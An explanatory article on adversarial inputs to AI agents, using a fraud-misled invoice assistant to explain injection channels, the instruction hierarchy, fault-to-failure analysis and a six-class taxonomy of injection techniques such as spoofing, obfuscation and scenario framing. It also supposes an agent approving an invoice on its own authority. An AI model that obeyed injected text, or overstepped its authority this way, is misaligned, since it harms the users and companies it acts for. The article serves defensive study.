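# How AI agents fail under deliberately misleading inputs: tracing, classifying and measuring the failures

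## Agents, and inputs made to mislead them

An AI agent is a language model inside a program that lets it call tools, observe the results and choose further actions. A chatbot only replies, whereas an agent can search a mailbox, edit a file or send money. To do so, it has to read material from other people, some of whom may have written or altered it to make the agent deviate from its task or its rules. Such material is called an adversarial input. It can be obvious, such as an order to the agent in the middle of a web page, or subtle, such as one changed digit in an account number.

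Suppose a company uses such an agent as an office assistant, and the finance manager tells it to pay the month's approved invoices. The assistant can read the company's email and attachments, look up the register where managers record approvals, call a payment tool, and keep notes for later months. Its specification (what it must achieve, what must stay true meanwhile, which actions it may take and what resources it may use) amounts to paying every approved invoice once, in the approved amount, to the supplier who issued it, and paying nothing else. One of the invoices comes from a genuine supplier, for work that the company ordered and a manager approved, but a fraudster with access to the supplier's email account altered it before it was sent.

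### One cycle of an agent

The harness is the program around the model, and the context is everything the model can read at one step. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) lists the parts of a harness as the loop, the tools, context management and the guardrails. Anthropic's model, Claude, has no access to earlier turns unless the harness supplies them, so at each turn the harness must send the instructions, the tool descriptions and the past actions again, along with anything new.

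*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and the invoice assistant would go through the same steps. First the harness gathers the operator's standing instructions, a description of each tool and the manager's request. Each message has a role, and the roles, from highest to lowest priority, are system, developer, user and assistant. Software then turns the text into tokens, which are integers that stand for entries in the model's vocabulary, and the model generates new tokens in reply. The reply is either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as a search of the mailbox for this month's invoices. The harness runs the search, appends the result to the context and queries the model again. In later rounds the model may request calls to open an attachment, then to look up an approval, then to pay. One user request can lead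 to hundreds of calls. The cycle stops when the model produces a message for the user instead of another call.

In Codex, each new prompt begins with the whole of the previous one, so an altered invoice that enters the context at the third call is still there at the thirtieth, when the model fills in the payment. Because the context can't grow forever, Codex replaces the history with a shorter list of items that represents it once the context passes a set length. Anthropic also describes a memory folder where the model can save files to read later. The invoice assistant might save the supplier's "new" bank details there. The next month, it would read them back as its own notes, without the altered invoice in its context.

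### Where an outsider can write

Few attackers can edit the operator's instructions or type into the manager's chat window, but they do not need to, because many other inputs reach the agent's context.

| Channel | How an outsider's text gets in |
|---|---|
| Documents and files | Someone attaches, shares or publishes one, and the agent opens it |
| Web pages | The owner of the site writes it, or a visitor posts a review or a comment |
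| Emails | Anyone who has the address can send one |
| Screenshots | Words visible on the screen can carry an instruction just as typed words can |
| Tool descriptions | The operator of an outside tool server writes them, and can change them |
| Tool results | An honest tool fetches text that a dishonest person wrote |
| Stored memory | The agent saves something it read in one of the other channels |
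| Other agents' messages | An attacker misleads one agent, which passes the result on |

Tool descriptions are the least obvious route for misleading inputs. Many agents connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. Bolin notes that an MCP server can change its list of tools mid-conversation, and that the sandbox around Codex's own command-line tool does not cover tools from MCP servers.

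In *SoK*, a survey of how attackers construct prompt injections, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) condensed several vendors' documents into a ranking of how much authority a model should give each channel. The platform's system prompt has full authority below the model maker's own hard rules, the developer's prompt has high authority, and the end user's message has medium authority. Tool outputs, retrieved documents, web pages, messages from subordinate agents, MCP tool descriptions, automatically saved memory, uploaded files and text that the user merely quotes have no authority. They may inform the model, but by default they must not override an instruction from a higher-ranked channel, however authoritative their wording. The ranking is not a standard, and vendors differ on parts of it, but every channel in the table above belongs at or near the bottom.

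A single tool result can also mix more and less reliable material. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of an email tool. The mail service generates the sender field, so the agent has some reason to rely on it, but the sender writes the subject and body and can put anything there. The agent receives all three in one block of text.

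### One sequence of tokens

Vendors' documents rank the channels, and training teaches a model to follow that ranking to a degree, but nothing inside the model enforces it. *Are You Reading the Right Thing* (2026) explains that the harness joins sources of different trust into a single sequence of tokens, all of which the same layers of the network process. A role label is part of that sequence, and the model may or may not give it weight.

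Older software had a related problem called SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a field meant for a name or an address, and the database runs it. Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that he named it after SQL injection because both come from mixing trusted with untrusted content. The US standards institute NIST (2025) also calls the underlying flaw similar. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C agrees that the two are alike but thinks the comparison is dangerous because it suggests that prompt injection can be fixed too. Programmers can stop SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep the command and the values separate so that the database never interprets a value as a command. A language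 model has no such separation, because it handles all its input the same way, by predicting the next token. He concludes that developers may never fully close the gap. This is a judgement about present models, not a proof, but it explains why training a model to favour instructions over data, or marking the data as data, lowers the risk without removing it.

In a chatbot, this weakness mostly produces a bad answer, which the user can read and discard. In an agent, the next token may be part of a tool call. In the worst case, according to David C, this is as bad as giving the attacker direct access to the agent's tools. The fraudster in the invoice example can only send email, but the assistant can make payments. If the fraudster's text steers the assistant into paying, someone with no right to move the company's money has moved it through a program that had that right. Security engineers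 call a program misused in this way a confused deputy.

*AgentSys* (2026) adds that the user doesn't have to do anything wrong, because an ordinary request to fetch a page or open a file is enough to bring in the hostile text. An attacker can also plant the same text on many pages and reach many agents without contacting them.

### Direct and indirect injection, and jailbreaking

Prompt injection is adversarial text that the model follows as an instruction, contrary to the instructions of its user or operator. Damianakis and Psounis write the context as *C* = ⟨*s*, *u*, *d*⟩, where *s* is the system prompt, *u* the user's message and *d* the data, which includes documents, tool outputs, memory and other agents' replies. The model should follow *s* and *u*, and treat *d* as material to work on. The attacker places text *x* somewhere in *C* to make the response break the rules in *s* or defeat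 the intent of *u*.

If *x* goes into *u*, the injection is direct, and the attacker is the user. For example, an employee might type a message into the invoice assistant's chat window to get around the operator's payment limit. If *x* goes into *d*, the injection is indirect, and the user is usually a victim. For example, the fraudster might add a line to the invoice that tells the assistant to send the money elsewhere. *Who Is Your Agent Serving* (2026) describes the typical indirect injection as involving three parties: a user with a legitimate task, an agent that acts for the user, and an outside source that the agent consults. It credits Greshake and colleagues (2023) with an early demonstration of indirect injection across applications built on language models.

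Such a line may also have no effect. *Are You Reading the Right Thing* distinguishes between an instruction being injected and an attack succeeding, because a model can read the line, even identify it as hostile, and carry on with the user's task. An order hidden in an invoice is an attempted attack, and the assistant fails only if it does something its specification rules out.

Jailbreaking means getting a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. Writers disagree about how it relates to injection. NIST treats a jailbreak as one kind of direct prompting attack, while Willison considers it a different issue and regrets that many people now use "prompt injection" for it. Damianakis and Psounis distinguish the two most clearly. They define a jailbreak by its target, the model's safety training, and an injection by its method, overriding someone's instructions with text that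 has no authority to do so. The two overlap, but neither contains the other. For example, making a translation tool write computer code is an injection that breaches no safety training, while coaxing forbidden content out of a bare model is a jailbreak but not an injection, because there is no system prompt or user's task to override.

The invoice example shows why it is useful to distinguish misleading inputs from jailbreaks. Paying a supplier is ordinary, lawful work that no developer trains an office assistant to refuse. A model that withstands every known jailbreak could still pay the invoice, since the payment is wrong only because the money goes to a fraudster.

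### False content, accidents and overreach

The fraudster does not need to insert an instruction. He can change only the account number on the invoice. The assistant reads the invoice, finds the approval in the register, checks that the amounts agree, and pays, following the manager's instructions throughout. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) observes that once attacks become this plausible, screening inputs for them amounts to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. Nothing on the invoice shows that the account number is false. To discover that, the assistant would have to compare it with last month's invoice or have someone phone the supplier.

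Choi and colleagues study a more elaborate deception, in which the attacker disguises his text as data that the agent has reason to trust. For example, he might write the body of an email so that the model takes part of it for a second message from a different sender. The attacker can write only to the data that outsiders control. An instruction injection makes the model treat his text as part of its instructions, so the agent takes up the attacker's task. The disguise instead makes the model treat the text as data from the tool itself, so the agent continues with the user's task but relies on information supplied by the attacker. Choi and colleagues count this as a kind of indirect prompt injection, but the narrower definition excludes it because it requires the model to obey the text as an instruction. The distinction matters in practice because a safeguard that stops an agent from following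 instructions in an email does not stop it from accepting false information there.

False content can also be accidental. According to UT Austin course slides on agent safety, an attacker "or accident" may control what an agent reads, and the slides mention a stale file among the sources. If the supplier's own clerk had mistyped the account number or sent the invoice on an old template, the assistant would have gone wrong in the same way. The difference is that a fraudster who fails can change the wording, the timing or the target and try again.

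An agent can also do harm when nobody has misled it, deliberately or by mistake. Suppose the assistant finds an invoice with no approval and, to complete the month, itself enters the approval in the register. It has overstepped its task, even though every document it read was accurate.

*Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019), from Microsoft and Harvard, was an early attempt to classify harm with and without an attacker in one scheme. It lists eleven intentional failures, which an active adversary causes, and six unintentional ones, in which a system produces a formally correct but completely unsafe result. The paper predates the term "prompt injection", and many of its examples concern image classifiers, such as a medical scan that an attacker alters with added noise. The unintentional failures include reward hacking, where a system exploits the gap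 between the reward its designer specified and the one the designer intended, and side effects. The paper illustrates side effects with a borrowed example, similar to that of the assistant and its register, in which a cleaning robot is rewarded only for moving a box and so will probably knock over a vase in its way.

One column of their table is still useful. It records whether each attack violates the traditional notion of access or authorisation. Seven of the eleven do not, because the attacker submits a query or a sample as any legitimate user might. Indirect injection doesn't either. Anyone may send a company an email, and the mail system is working as it should when it delivers one from a fraudster.

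Siva Kumar and colleagues divide failures into intentional and unintentional, but the unintentional category is too broad for agents. It groups noisy or distorted inputs with side effects and reward hacking. If an invoice is mistyped, an investigator can find and correct the wrong input, but if an assistant approves an invoice on its own authority, a search of its mailbox would find only accurate invoices.

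## Telling the fault, the error and the failure apart

Suppose the fraudster succeeds and the assistant pays him. Engineers of fault-tolerant computers would call the altered invoice a fault, the wrong bank details in the assistant's plan an error, and the payment a failure. They distinguish the three because each calls for a different response. A company can stop altered invoices from arriving, correct a plan before anyone acts on it, or try to recover a payment.

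### The chain from fault to failure

The usual definitions of fault, error and failure come from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), by Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues. They go back to a committee that computer engineers formed in 1980, when work on dependability dealt mainly with accidents. A 1992 version added malicious faults, so the definitions now cover a forged account number as well as a mistyped one.

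A system's service is the behaviour its users perceive, and those users may be people or other systems. A failure is an event in which that service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. An agent's state includes its context, any plan the model has written there, the files in its memory folder and the tool call it is about to make. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error. Investigators can observe a failure, such as a wrong payment, and can read an error in a written plan, but they have to argue that a particular fault caused the error.

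A fault can lie dormant in a system for years. It produces an error only when something activates it, usually an input that reaches the faulty part. Faults can also come from outside, but an external fault does harm only if the system already contains a vulnerability, which Avizienis and colleagues define as an internal fault that enables an external one to harm the system. Security engineers call a malicious external fault an attack.

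The paper sorts faults by eight criteria, such as whether they arise inside or outside the system and whether someone meant harm. The criteria allow 256 combinations, of which the paper identifies 31 as likely. In a conventional software exploit, the attacker's script is a malicious fault that comes from outside the system while it is in use. The flaw it exploits, such as a missing check on input length, is inside the system, dates from its development and is typically an honest mistake.

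When one component sends a wrong result to another, the sender's failure is an external fault for the receiver. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) applies this to agents. If someone misconfigures a tool server, the misconfiguration is the fault and the malformed result is the server's failure. For the agent that called the tool, the server's failure is an external fault. Whether an event counts as a fault or a failure therefore depends on where one draws the boundary of the system.

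Other writers use these terms differently. Yu, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems*, keep the 2004 definition of a failure but define a fault as the root cause of a failure, with no error between the two. They therefore have no term for false bank details that sit in a plan until someone corrects them. A security survey, *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026), uses "threat" for a potential harmful event, whereas Avizienis and colleagues use it for faults, errors and failures.

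### Attack, vulnerability and intrusion

The European research project MAFTIA (Malicious- and Accidental-Fault Tolerance for Internet Applications), which ran from 2000 to 2002, worked out how the chain applies to attacks. *MAFTIA concepts*, Deswarte and Powell's slides on the project, gives the example of a satellite whose on-board computer lacks shielding. A cosmic ray strikes the computer and flips a bit. The ray is an external fault and the lack of shielding is a vulnerability. Together they produce a new internal fault, the flipped bit. An attack on a networked computer follows the same pattern, and the internal fault it produces is called an intrusion. The last column of the table extends this scheme to the invoice assistant.

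| | Satellite computer | Networked computer | Invoice assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| External fault | Cosmic ray | Attack | Altered invoice |
| Vulnerability | Lack of shielding | Account with a default password | Poor separation of instructions from data |
| Resulting internal fault | Flipped bit | Intrusion | The model follows a line in the invoice as an instruction |

An intrusion is an attack that has at least partly succeeded, but it does not necessarily cause a failure. Someone who logs in with a default password, for example, may do no damage. MAFTIA aimed for intrusion tolerance, where the system keeps delivering correct service even after an attacker has got into part of it.

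### A specification for an agent

Nobody can call a payment a failure without a standard to judge it by. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, a study of where errors enter agents' runs, write the specification as

*S* = (*G*, *I*, *A*, *B*)

where *G* is the outcome the agent must bring about, *I* the set of invariants (conditions that must stay true along the way), *A* the set of authorised actions and *B* the budget of resources. For the invoice assistant, these might be:

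- *G*: at the end, the supplier of each approved invoice has received the approved amount once.
- *I*: the register of approvals stays as the managers left it, and total payments never exceed total approvals.
- *A*: read the mailbox and its attachments, look up approvals, save notes, and pay an approved invoice to the supplier who issued it.
- *B*: two hours and 500 tool calls.

Suppose a run takes the actions *a*₀, …, *a*ₙ₋₁ and passes through the states *x*₀, …, *x*ₙ. The agent has completed its task if *G* holds in the final state *x*ₙ. Policy-compliant completion, as Wang and colleagues call it, also requires every action *a*ₜ to belong to *A* and every invariant in *I* to hold wherever it applies.

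Each member of *A* is a specific action, including details such as a payment's amount and recipient. The assistant has permission to use the payment tool, and the bank will carry out any payment it requests, but the only payments in *A* are those of the right amount to the right supplier. An access control that only decides whether the assistant may use the tool cannot distinguish these payments from others.

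A run can therefore reach *G* and still fail. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) analyses a case from AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks on agents. The user asks the agent to pay a bill, but the bill contains an instruction to pay the attacker a fixed sum as well. The agent pays the attacker and then the bill. *G* holds because the bill was paid, so a test that checked only the user's request would record a success. The run is a failure because the payment to the attacker is outside *A*.

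The paper compares this agent with a reference agent that carries out the original plan. The plan contains one payment command, so the reference agent pays at most once, while the misled agent pays twice. Counting payments reveals the attack on the bill, but it would miss a fraud that only replaces the account number on an invoice, because the victim would still pay once.

Wang and colleagues also allow for safe termination, in which the agent stops or refers the matter to a person in a way the specification permits. If the company's rules require the assistant to hold any invoice with unfamiliar bank details, holding one is not a failure, even though the supplier has not been paid.

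Untrusted content may inform a task but cannot authorise departures from it, as *On Task, Off Track* (2026) also holds, so an invoice cannot add an extra payment to *A*. The rule is less decisive about the account number, because a company expects to find that information on an invoice.

### The altered invoice, step by step

In one version of the fraud, the altered invoice includes an added instruction for the assistant to send the money to a different account.

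The chain begins outside the company, where the fraudster got into the supplier's email account, perhaps through a weak password. The supplier's mail system then sent an invoice that the supplier had not written. This is a failure of the supplier's email service, and the altered text it delivered is an external fault for the assistant. Because the fraudster meant harm, the fault is an attack.

The vulnerability, the model's poor separation of instructions from data, already existed. It stayed dormant in earlier months because no genuine invoice contained instructions for the assistant.

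When the harness opens the attachment, the added line enters the context. Nothing in the assistant's state is false yet, because the context contains an accurate copy of a fraudulent document. The model then follows the line as an instruction, which is the intrusion, and writes a plan that gives the fraudster's account as the supplier's. These false bank details are the error. Avizienis and colleagues would call the error latent because no check has flagged it.

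The same model might ignore the line on another run with the same invoice. The 2004 paper calls a fault elusive if nobody can reliably reproduce the conditions that activate it, and this vulnerability may well be elusive. A correct payment on a second run therefore doesn't show that the vulnerability is gone.

The model then copies the account number from its plan into a payment call, but the company hasn't lost anything yet. The failure occurs when the payment tool carries out the call and the money leaves the company's account. The payment is not in *A*, and *G* doesn't hold either, since the supplier has received nothing.

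The company's ledger now shows the invoice as settled. The assistant's failure becomes an external fault for anyone who relies on the ledger. A clerk who sees the entry may reject the supplier's reminder, and the company would then wrong the supplier a second time.

If the fraudster adds no instruction and changes only the account number, the altered invoice is still the external fault, the false details in the plan are still the error and the payment is still the failure. But the vulnerability is now that the model relied on data nobody checked.

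### Two errors without a failure

Many errors never cause a failure. According to Avizienis and colleagues, whether an error causes one depends on how much redundancy the system has and whether the system ever uses the part of its state that is wrong. Either factor could prevent harm to the company here.

Suppose the harness compares the account number in every payment call with a list of suppliers' bank details that only the finance department can edit. The model requests a payment to the fraudster, the harness finds no match and blocks it, and a clerk phones the supplier on a number the company already had. The clerk then has the assistant pay the right account. The false details in the plan were an error, but no failure followed. The list is what the 2004 paper calls protective redundancy. The company keeps the account number in two places, so one wrong copy is not enough to misdirect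 a payment.

As a component, the model failed in this variant, because it passed a wrong call to the harness. The assistant as a whole did not fail, because the call never left the system. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) relies on this difference when it argues that careful designers may be able to build a secure agent around a vulnerable model.

Now suppose there is no such list. Before the payment is due, the supplier notices that it left out an order number and sends a corrected invoice, which the fraudster fails to intercept. The assistant reads the new invoice, replaces the bank details in its plan with the genuine ones, and pays the right account. The error disappeared because the assistant happened to overwrite it. If the manager had cancelled the order instead, the false details would have stayed in the plan but done no harm, because no payment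 would have used them.

A count of misdirected payments would be zero in both variants. But the company with the list has a refused call in its logs, so it knows that someone attacked it. The lucky company doesn't know about the attack, and its assistant is as vulnerable as before.

### Unwritten specifications

The specification above is clear because the example is invented. A real finance manager would type one sentence, and *S* would be someone's reconstruction of what the manager wanted. Suppose an invoice arrives with new bank details, and the assistant, to be careful, writes back to the sender to ask whether they are genuine. The fraudster, who controls the mailbox, replies that they are. Nobody had specified whether the assistant was allowed to write to suppliers, or whether it should have known to check through another channel.

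Avizienis and colleagues judge failure against a system's function, meaning what people intend it to do, rather than against its written specification. A service can meet the specification and still be unacceptable, in which case the fault is in the specification. People may recognise this only when they see the consequences, and the paper accepts that failures can be "subjective and disputable".

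The repair depends on whether the assistant broke a rule. If it did, the software team should change the assistant. If there was no rule, the company should write one, and whoever gave the assistant its task bears more of the responsibility. Hindsight makes this hard to judge fairly, because after a loss people tend to be sure that *A* never included the payment.

Some disputes about vulnerabilities are about the specification. The security vendor TecnetOne describes a disagreement between Microsoft and a researcher named Russell over Microsoft's assistant, Copilot. By TecnetOne's account, Russell regards any behaviour that lets users push Copilot beyond its intended limits as a security concern, whereas Microsoft calls it a vulnerability only if it clearly violates a security boundary. They could agree about everything Copilot did and still disagree about whether it was vulnerable, because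 they judge it by different versions of *A*.

### Stored items that are intact and false

An ordinary integrity check compares a stored item with what was originally saved, to see whether anyone has tampered with it. Wang and colleagues point out that in an agent an intact item can still be wrong, because its correctness depends on what it means and where it came from. Suppose the assistant saved the fraudster's account number in its notes. The assistant had permission to write notes, and no digit has changed since. The note is still an error, because any payment that relies on it will go to the fraudster.

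The 2004 definitions can cover such a note, but they fit it awkwardly. They define integrity as the absence of improper alterations to a system's state, and "improper" covers more than "unauthorised". But we can't tell from the assistant's state alone whether the alteration was improper, because that depends on who owns the bank account. A note can also become an error without anyone changing it, if the supplier changes banks.

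The wording of the note also matters. The note "The supplier's account number is X" is false, but it would be true if it named its source: "The invoice of 3 March gave the account number as X". Naming the source also gives the assistant, or a clerk, a reason to check the invoice before paying. The useful repair is therefore to store each fact with its source and compare it with an independent record before acting on it. Restoring the notes from a backup will not help if the backup contains the same false number, and neither will tighter control over who can edit the file, because only the assistant edited it.

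### The attacker's text or the model's weakness

People also disagree about the cause of a failure. The victim of the fraud will probably blame the altered invoice, while a security researcher is more likely to blame the model, because the next attacker can exploit the same weakness. Avizienis and colleagues count both as faults and observe that investigators often find several faults behind one failure.

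The result of an experiment depends on what the experimenter varies, so an experiment won't settle the matter. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) describes a benchmark that records a clean run for every input, then repeats the run with a fault in the agent's environment while keeping the model and the task the same. The clean run is meant to show that the problem came from the environment and not from a mistake by the model. In the invoice example, this method would identify the altered text as the cause, since the assistant pays correctly when the invoice is genuine.

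Varying the model instead changes where the fault seems to lie. *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (Rubey, Coalson and colleagues, 2026) tested three undamaged models on AgentDojo as a baseline. The attacks succeeded in 2.6% of cases against Qwen3.8-27B and in 51.3% against Granite4.1-30B. The sets of cases were not identical, because the study counted only those in which the agent received the injection and also completed the user's task, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the outcome depends heavily on the model.

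The payment required both the text and the weakness. Calling one of them *the* cause means deciding what to repair and who should repair it.

If the company blames the text, it will screen incoming documents for similar wording, ask the supplier to secure its mailbox, and report the fraudster to the police. The fraudster is morally responsible, but a repair aimed at one text may leave the weakness in place. The security firm Zenity showed that a message could make an agent built with Microsoft's Copilot Studio leak large amounts of data, and Microsoft fixed the problem in late April 2025. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025) suggests that the fix was probably a filter on prompts. The fix stops the attack Zenity described, but Zenity warned that classifiers and blocklists are not enough, because attackers write in natural language.

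If the company blames the model's weakness, responsibility moves to the product's supplier. Microsoft handled EchoLeak this way, a flaw that let an email make Copilot search internal files and extract sensitive data. Fortune (2025) reports that the security firm Aim found the flaw in January and notified Microsoft's security response centre, and that Microsoft took five months to address it.

It is less clear what repairing the model would mean. Microsoft (2025) traces the weakness to instruction tuning, the training that lets users direct a model in ordinary language. The property that makes the attack possible also makes the model useful, so one could object that it isn't a fault. The 2004 taxonomy can still classify it as one, because it allows that a vulnerability may result from a deliberate development decision, made for economic reasons or ease of use. But classifying it as a fault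 doesn't mean it can be removed. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) concludes from a review of defences that the problem lies in the architecture and that a better system prompt will not remove it.

The remaining fault is the company's own decision to let such a model move money without an independent check. In the invoice example, this is the easiest fault to repair, because the finance department can add a list of bank details this week. David C, whose post for the NCSC describes a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy", gives similar advice. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* quotes him as saying that developers should reduce the risk and impact of injection instead of hoping for a fix, and that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model. Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over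 true nature of AI prompt injection* reports that the NCSC addressed this advice to the people who design, build and operate such systems.

Avizienis and colleagues define trust as accepted dependence, and measure it by how little one system does to protect itself against another's failures. By that measure, a company that pays whatever account is listed on an invoice trusts every supplier's mailbox completely, even if nobody at the company decided to.

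An incident report should therefore list the altered text, the model's weakness and the missing check separately, and name someone to deal with each. Deswarte and Powell similarly argue that preventing intrusions requires both preventing vulnerabilities and deterring attacks. If the report form had only one box for the "root cause", the investigator would have to choose one of the three, and nobody would be assigned to the other two.

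### A hardware fault that helps the attacker

Rubey and colleagues studied what happens to an agent when a hardware fault similar to the satellite's flipped bit corrupts its language model. In each faulted run, they picked one of the model's weights (the numbers learned in training) at random, flipped two of its bits, and left it that way until the run ended. They chose two bits because the error correction in modern graphics processors can repair one. The harness, the tools and the test environment had no faults. The study covered 6,814 runs on three benchmarks, and more than 4,300 of those runs had a corrupted weight.

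Some of the resulting errors did not cause failures. When the corruption produced a malformed tool call, the agent still completed the user's task in 3.3% to 25.9% of runs, depending on the model. It recovered by noticing that the intended change had not happened, or by checking its call against the tool's description and correcting it. No agent recovered when the model repeated a single token until it reached its output limit. On HomeBench, a benchmark of smart-home commands, the share of exactly correct answers fell only from 75.6% to 71.4%, but the average output grew by 51.3%. A corrupted agent can therefore strain its budget *B* and still reach *G*.

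The random faults barely changed the average success rate of prompt injection on AgentDojo. It went from 32.7% to 32.5% for Qwen3.6-27B, from 2.6% to 3.0% for Qwen3.8-27B, and from 51.3% to 49.7% for Granite4.1-30B.

But an average over many random corruptions can hide a dangerous one. The researchers took a copy of Qwen3.6-27B with one corruption that had caused an injection to succeed, and ran it on all the AgentDojo cases. Attack success rose from 31.0% to 43.0% overall, and from 57.0% to 92.0% in the tests that imitate the workplace chat program Slack. The damaged agent completed 58.0% of the users' tasks, compared with 56.0% for the intact one, so its completion rate did not reveal the damage.

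In the terms of the 2004 taxonomy, these runs combined two independent faults. The flipped bits were internal and accidental, while the injected text was external and malicious. The flipped bits made the injected text more effective. An investigator who found the hostile text in the context and stopped there would miss them. Finding them would require giving the same input to an intact copy of the model many times, because an agent's behaviour varies from run to run.

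The 43.0% comes from one corruption of one model. The researchers selected that corruption because it had already helped an attack, so the figure doesn't measure how common such corruptions are. The flat averages suggest that they are rare, or that other corruptions offset them by making the model less susceptible. Rubey and colleagues call for more rigorous statistics to separate the effects of faults from ordinary variation. They studied random damage, so they did not show that an attacker could produce a useful corruption on purpose. If the invoice assistant suffered one by chance, reloading the weights would repair it, but only restore the assistant's original susceptibility, which was still 31.0% for the intact Qwen model.

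## Inputs that carry instructions

The line the fraudster added to the invoice had no authority over the assistant, but the assistant followed it. An attacker who can only write text with the lowest level of authority has to make the model misjudge that text, and can do so in several ways.

### The order of authority

The order of authority runs from the model's provider through the operator and the user to outside content, which should count only as data. OpenAI publishes its version as the Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, every policy and instruction has an authority level, and when two conflict, the model should follow the letter and spirit of the higher one. A small set of hard rules, mostly prohibitions, binds both developers and users. The rest are defaults that they can change. For example, a user who wants the model to roast him can override the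 default policy against abuse, but not the rule against helping to make a bomb.

The first version of OpenAI's Model Spec already covered text like the line in the invoice. It required models to treat any instructions inside quoted text, attached files and tool outputs as information by default, a rule the blogger thezvi quotes in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*.

OpenAI's rule is stricter than one that only settles conflicts. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), for example, defines five levels: the platform's rules (*L*₀), the developer's prompt, the user's settings, the user's message, and data and tool outputs (*L*₄). If instructions at two levels conflict, the model must follow the one at the lower-numbered level, but if they are compatible, it follows both. Suppose the altered invoice asks for a second payment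 to the fraudster as well as the one to the supplier. Nothing the manager typed forbids it, so a model that only looks for conflicts might make both payments. Under OpenAI's rule, the line is part of the invoice's content, and the manager's request is the only instruction.

The harness indicates a text's level to the model through the type of message that carries it. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) compares the interfaces of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and reduces their message types to three levels, from lowest to highest: tool, user and system. Some interfaces deliver tool results inside a user message, but the paper still places those results at the tool level.

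Developers teach a model the ranking by fine-tuning it on conversations that contain a conflict and the correct reply, or by showing it pairs of replies and training it to prefer the one that follows the ranking. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) lists other methods, such as adding a signal to each part of the input to mark its level. *IH-Challenge* (2026), a dataset for training models to follow the ranking, includes an attack that disguises a message as a system instruction and assigns it a high priority number to obtain a secret PIN.

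*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) reports that even after such training, a model can internally give more weight to a lower-ranked request than to the system's instruction. A few fixed levels may also be too coarse for an agent that takes instructions from many sources. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes that the harness attach a number to each instruction so that, for instance, a developer's configuration file can outrank a skill file. But the model reads these numbers as part of its prompt, so an attacker can try to forge them, as in the PIN example.

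### Six things an attacker can change

In their taxonomy PIAtlas, Damianakis and Psounis organise prompt injections by how the attacker builds the text. The request itself stays fixed. The fraudster wants the assistant to pay his account, and the taxonomy covers what else he can change in his text to make the model comply. They describe the model as making six decisions about any instruction it finds. It reads the text, attributes it to a source, ranks it against its other instructions, weighs the reasons for complying, judges the request in its situation, and chooses the form of its response. An attacker can interfere with each decision.

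**Instruction manipulation** changes the instruction. The simplest form is a direct command. Other forms cancel earlier instructions or present the attacker's request as one step of the user's task. All of these forms exploit models' training to follow instructions and the weak separation between instructions and data. The resulting error is a step in the assistant's plan that nobody with authority requested.

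**Structural spoofing** makes an instruction appear to come from a different source. Models are trained to rely on a particular conversational format, with its roles and markers, so an attacker's text in that format can pass for a message from the user or a result from a tool. The model's error is attributing the text to the wrong source.

Some projects make such forgeries easier. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) studied hidden text on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and discuss changes to it, and found projects that coordinate their own agents by leaving hidden markers in public discussions. Anyone who can comment can imitate a marker, and 47 of the markers, in ten projects, recorded an approval or a bypassed check. The invoice assistant would have the same problem if managers recorded approvals by email instead of in a register.

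**Obfuscation** makes hostile text harder to recognize on inspection. The attacker might encode it, translate it or break it into pieces. Filters mostly look for plain, familiar wording, and the examples that developers use to train models against attacks mostly contain such wording, but a model can read many other forms. If the harness has a filter, the first error occurs when the filter passes the hostile text as harmless. The model then decodes the text and acts on it.

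**Social engineering** gives the agent a false reason to comply. The fraudster might claim that a director has approved the new account, or that the supplier will stop deliveries tomorrow. The agent's error is a false belief about who is asking or why. Models learn from human writing to respond to social pressure, and training them to be helpful strengthens this tendency.

**Scenario framing** misrepresents the assistant's situation, for example as a simulation, a role-play or a special mode. A model's safe behaviour depends partly on the assistant role it learned in training, and because the model is good at role-play, a text can replace that role with another. The assistant might then act as if no real money were involved, or as if the company's limits didn't apply.

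**Output coercion** changes the required form of the response by dictating how the reply begins, fixing its format, or forbidding the model to refuse or ask a question. It exploits the formats that models learn in training and the fact that they generate text one token at a time. Once a reply has passed the point where the model would have declined, the model tends to continue. The resulting error is a response that leaves no room to express doubt, such as a completed payment form when the assistant should have queried the account number.

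The category of an attack depends on the words the model receives. A claim to be the manager is structural spoofing if the attacker makes it with a forged message tag, and social engineering if he makes it in ordinary prose. Damianakis and Psounis treat hiding a line from human readers in a web page's code as a way of delivering an attack. It isn't spoofing, social engineering or obfuscation, because the model receives the same words whether or not people can see them.

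They treat the number six as provisional and would merge two classes if models turned out to make both decisions at once. The six decisions are a simplified description of a model's behaviour, not of its architecture. To test the classes, they checked 1,488 categories from 44 earlier schemes. Of these, 779 matched at least one of the six classes, and the other 709 concerned something else, such as the attacker's goal. None needed a seventh class. This is reasonable evidence, although the people who designed the classes also did the matching.

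### What the collected attacks contain

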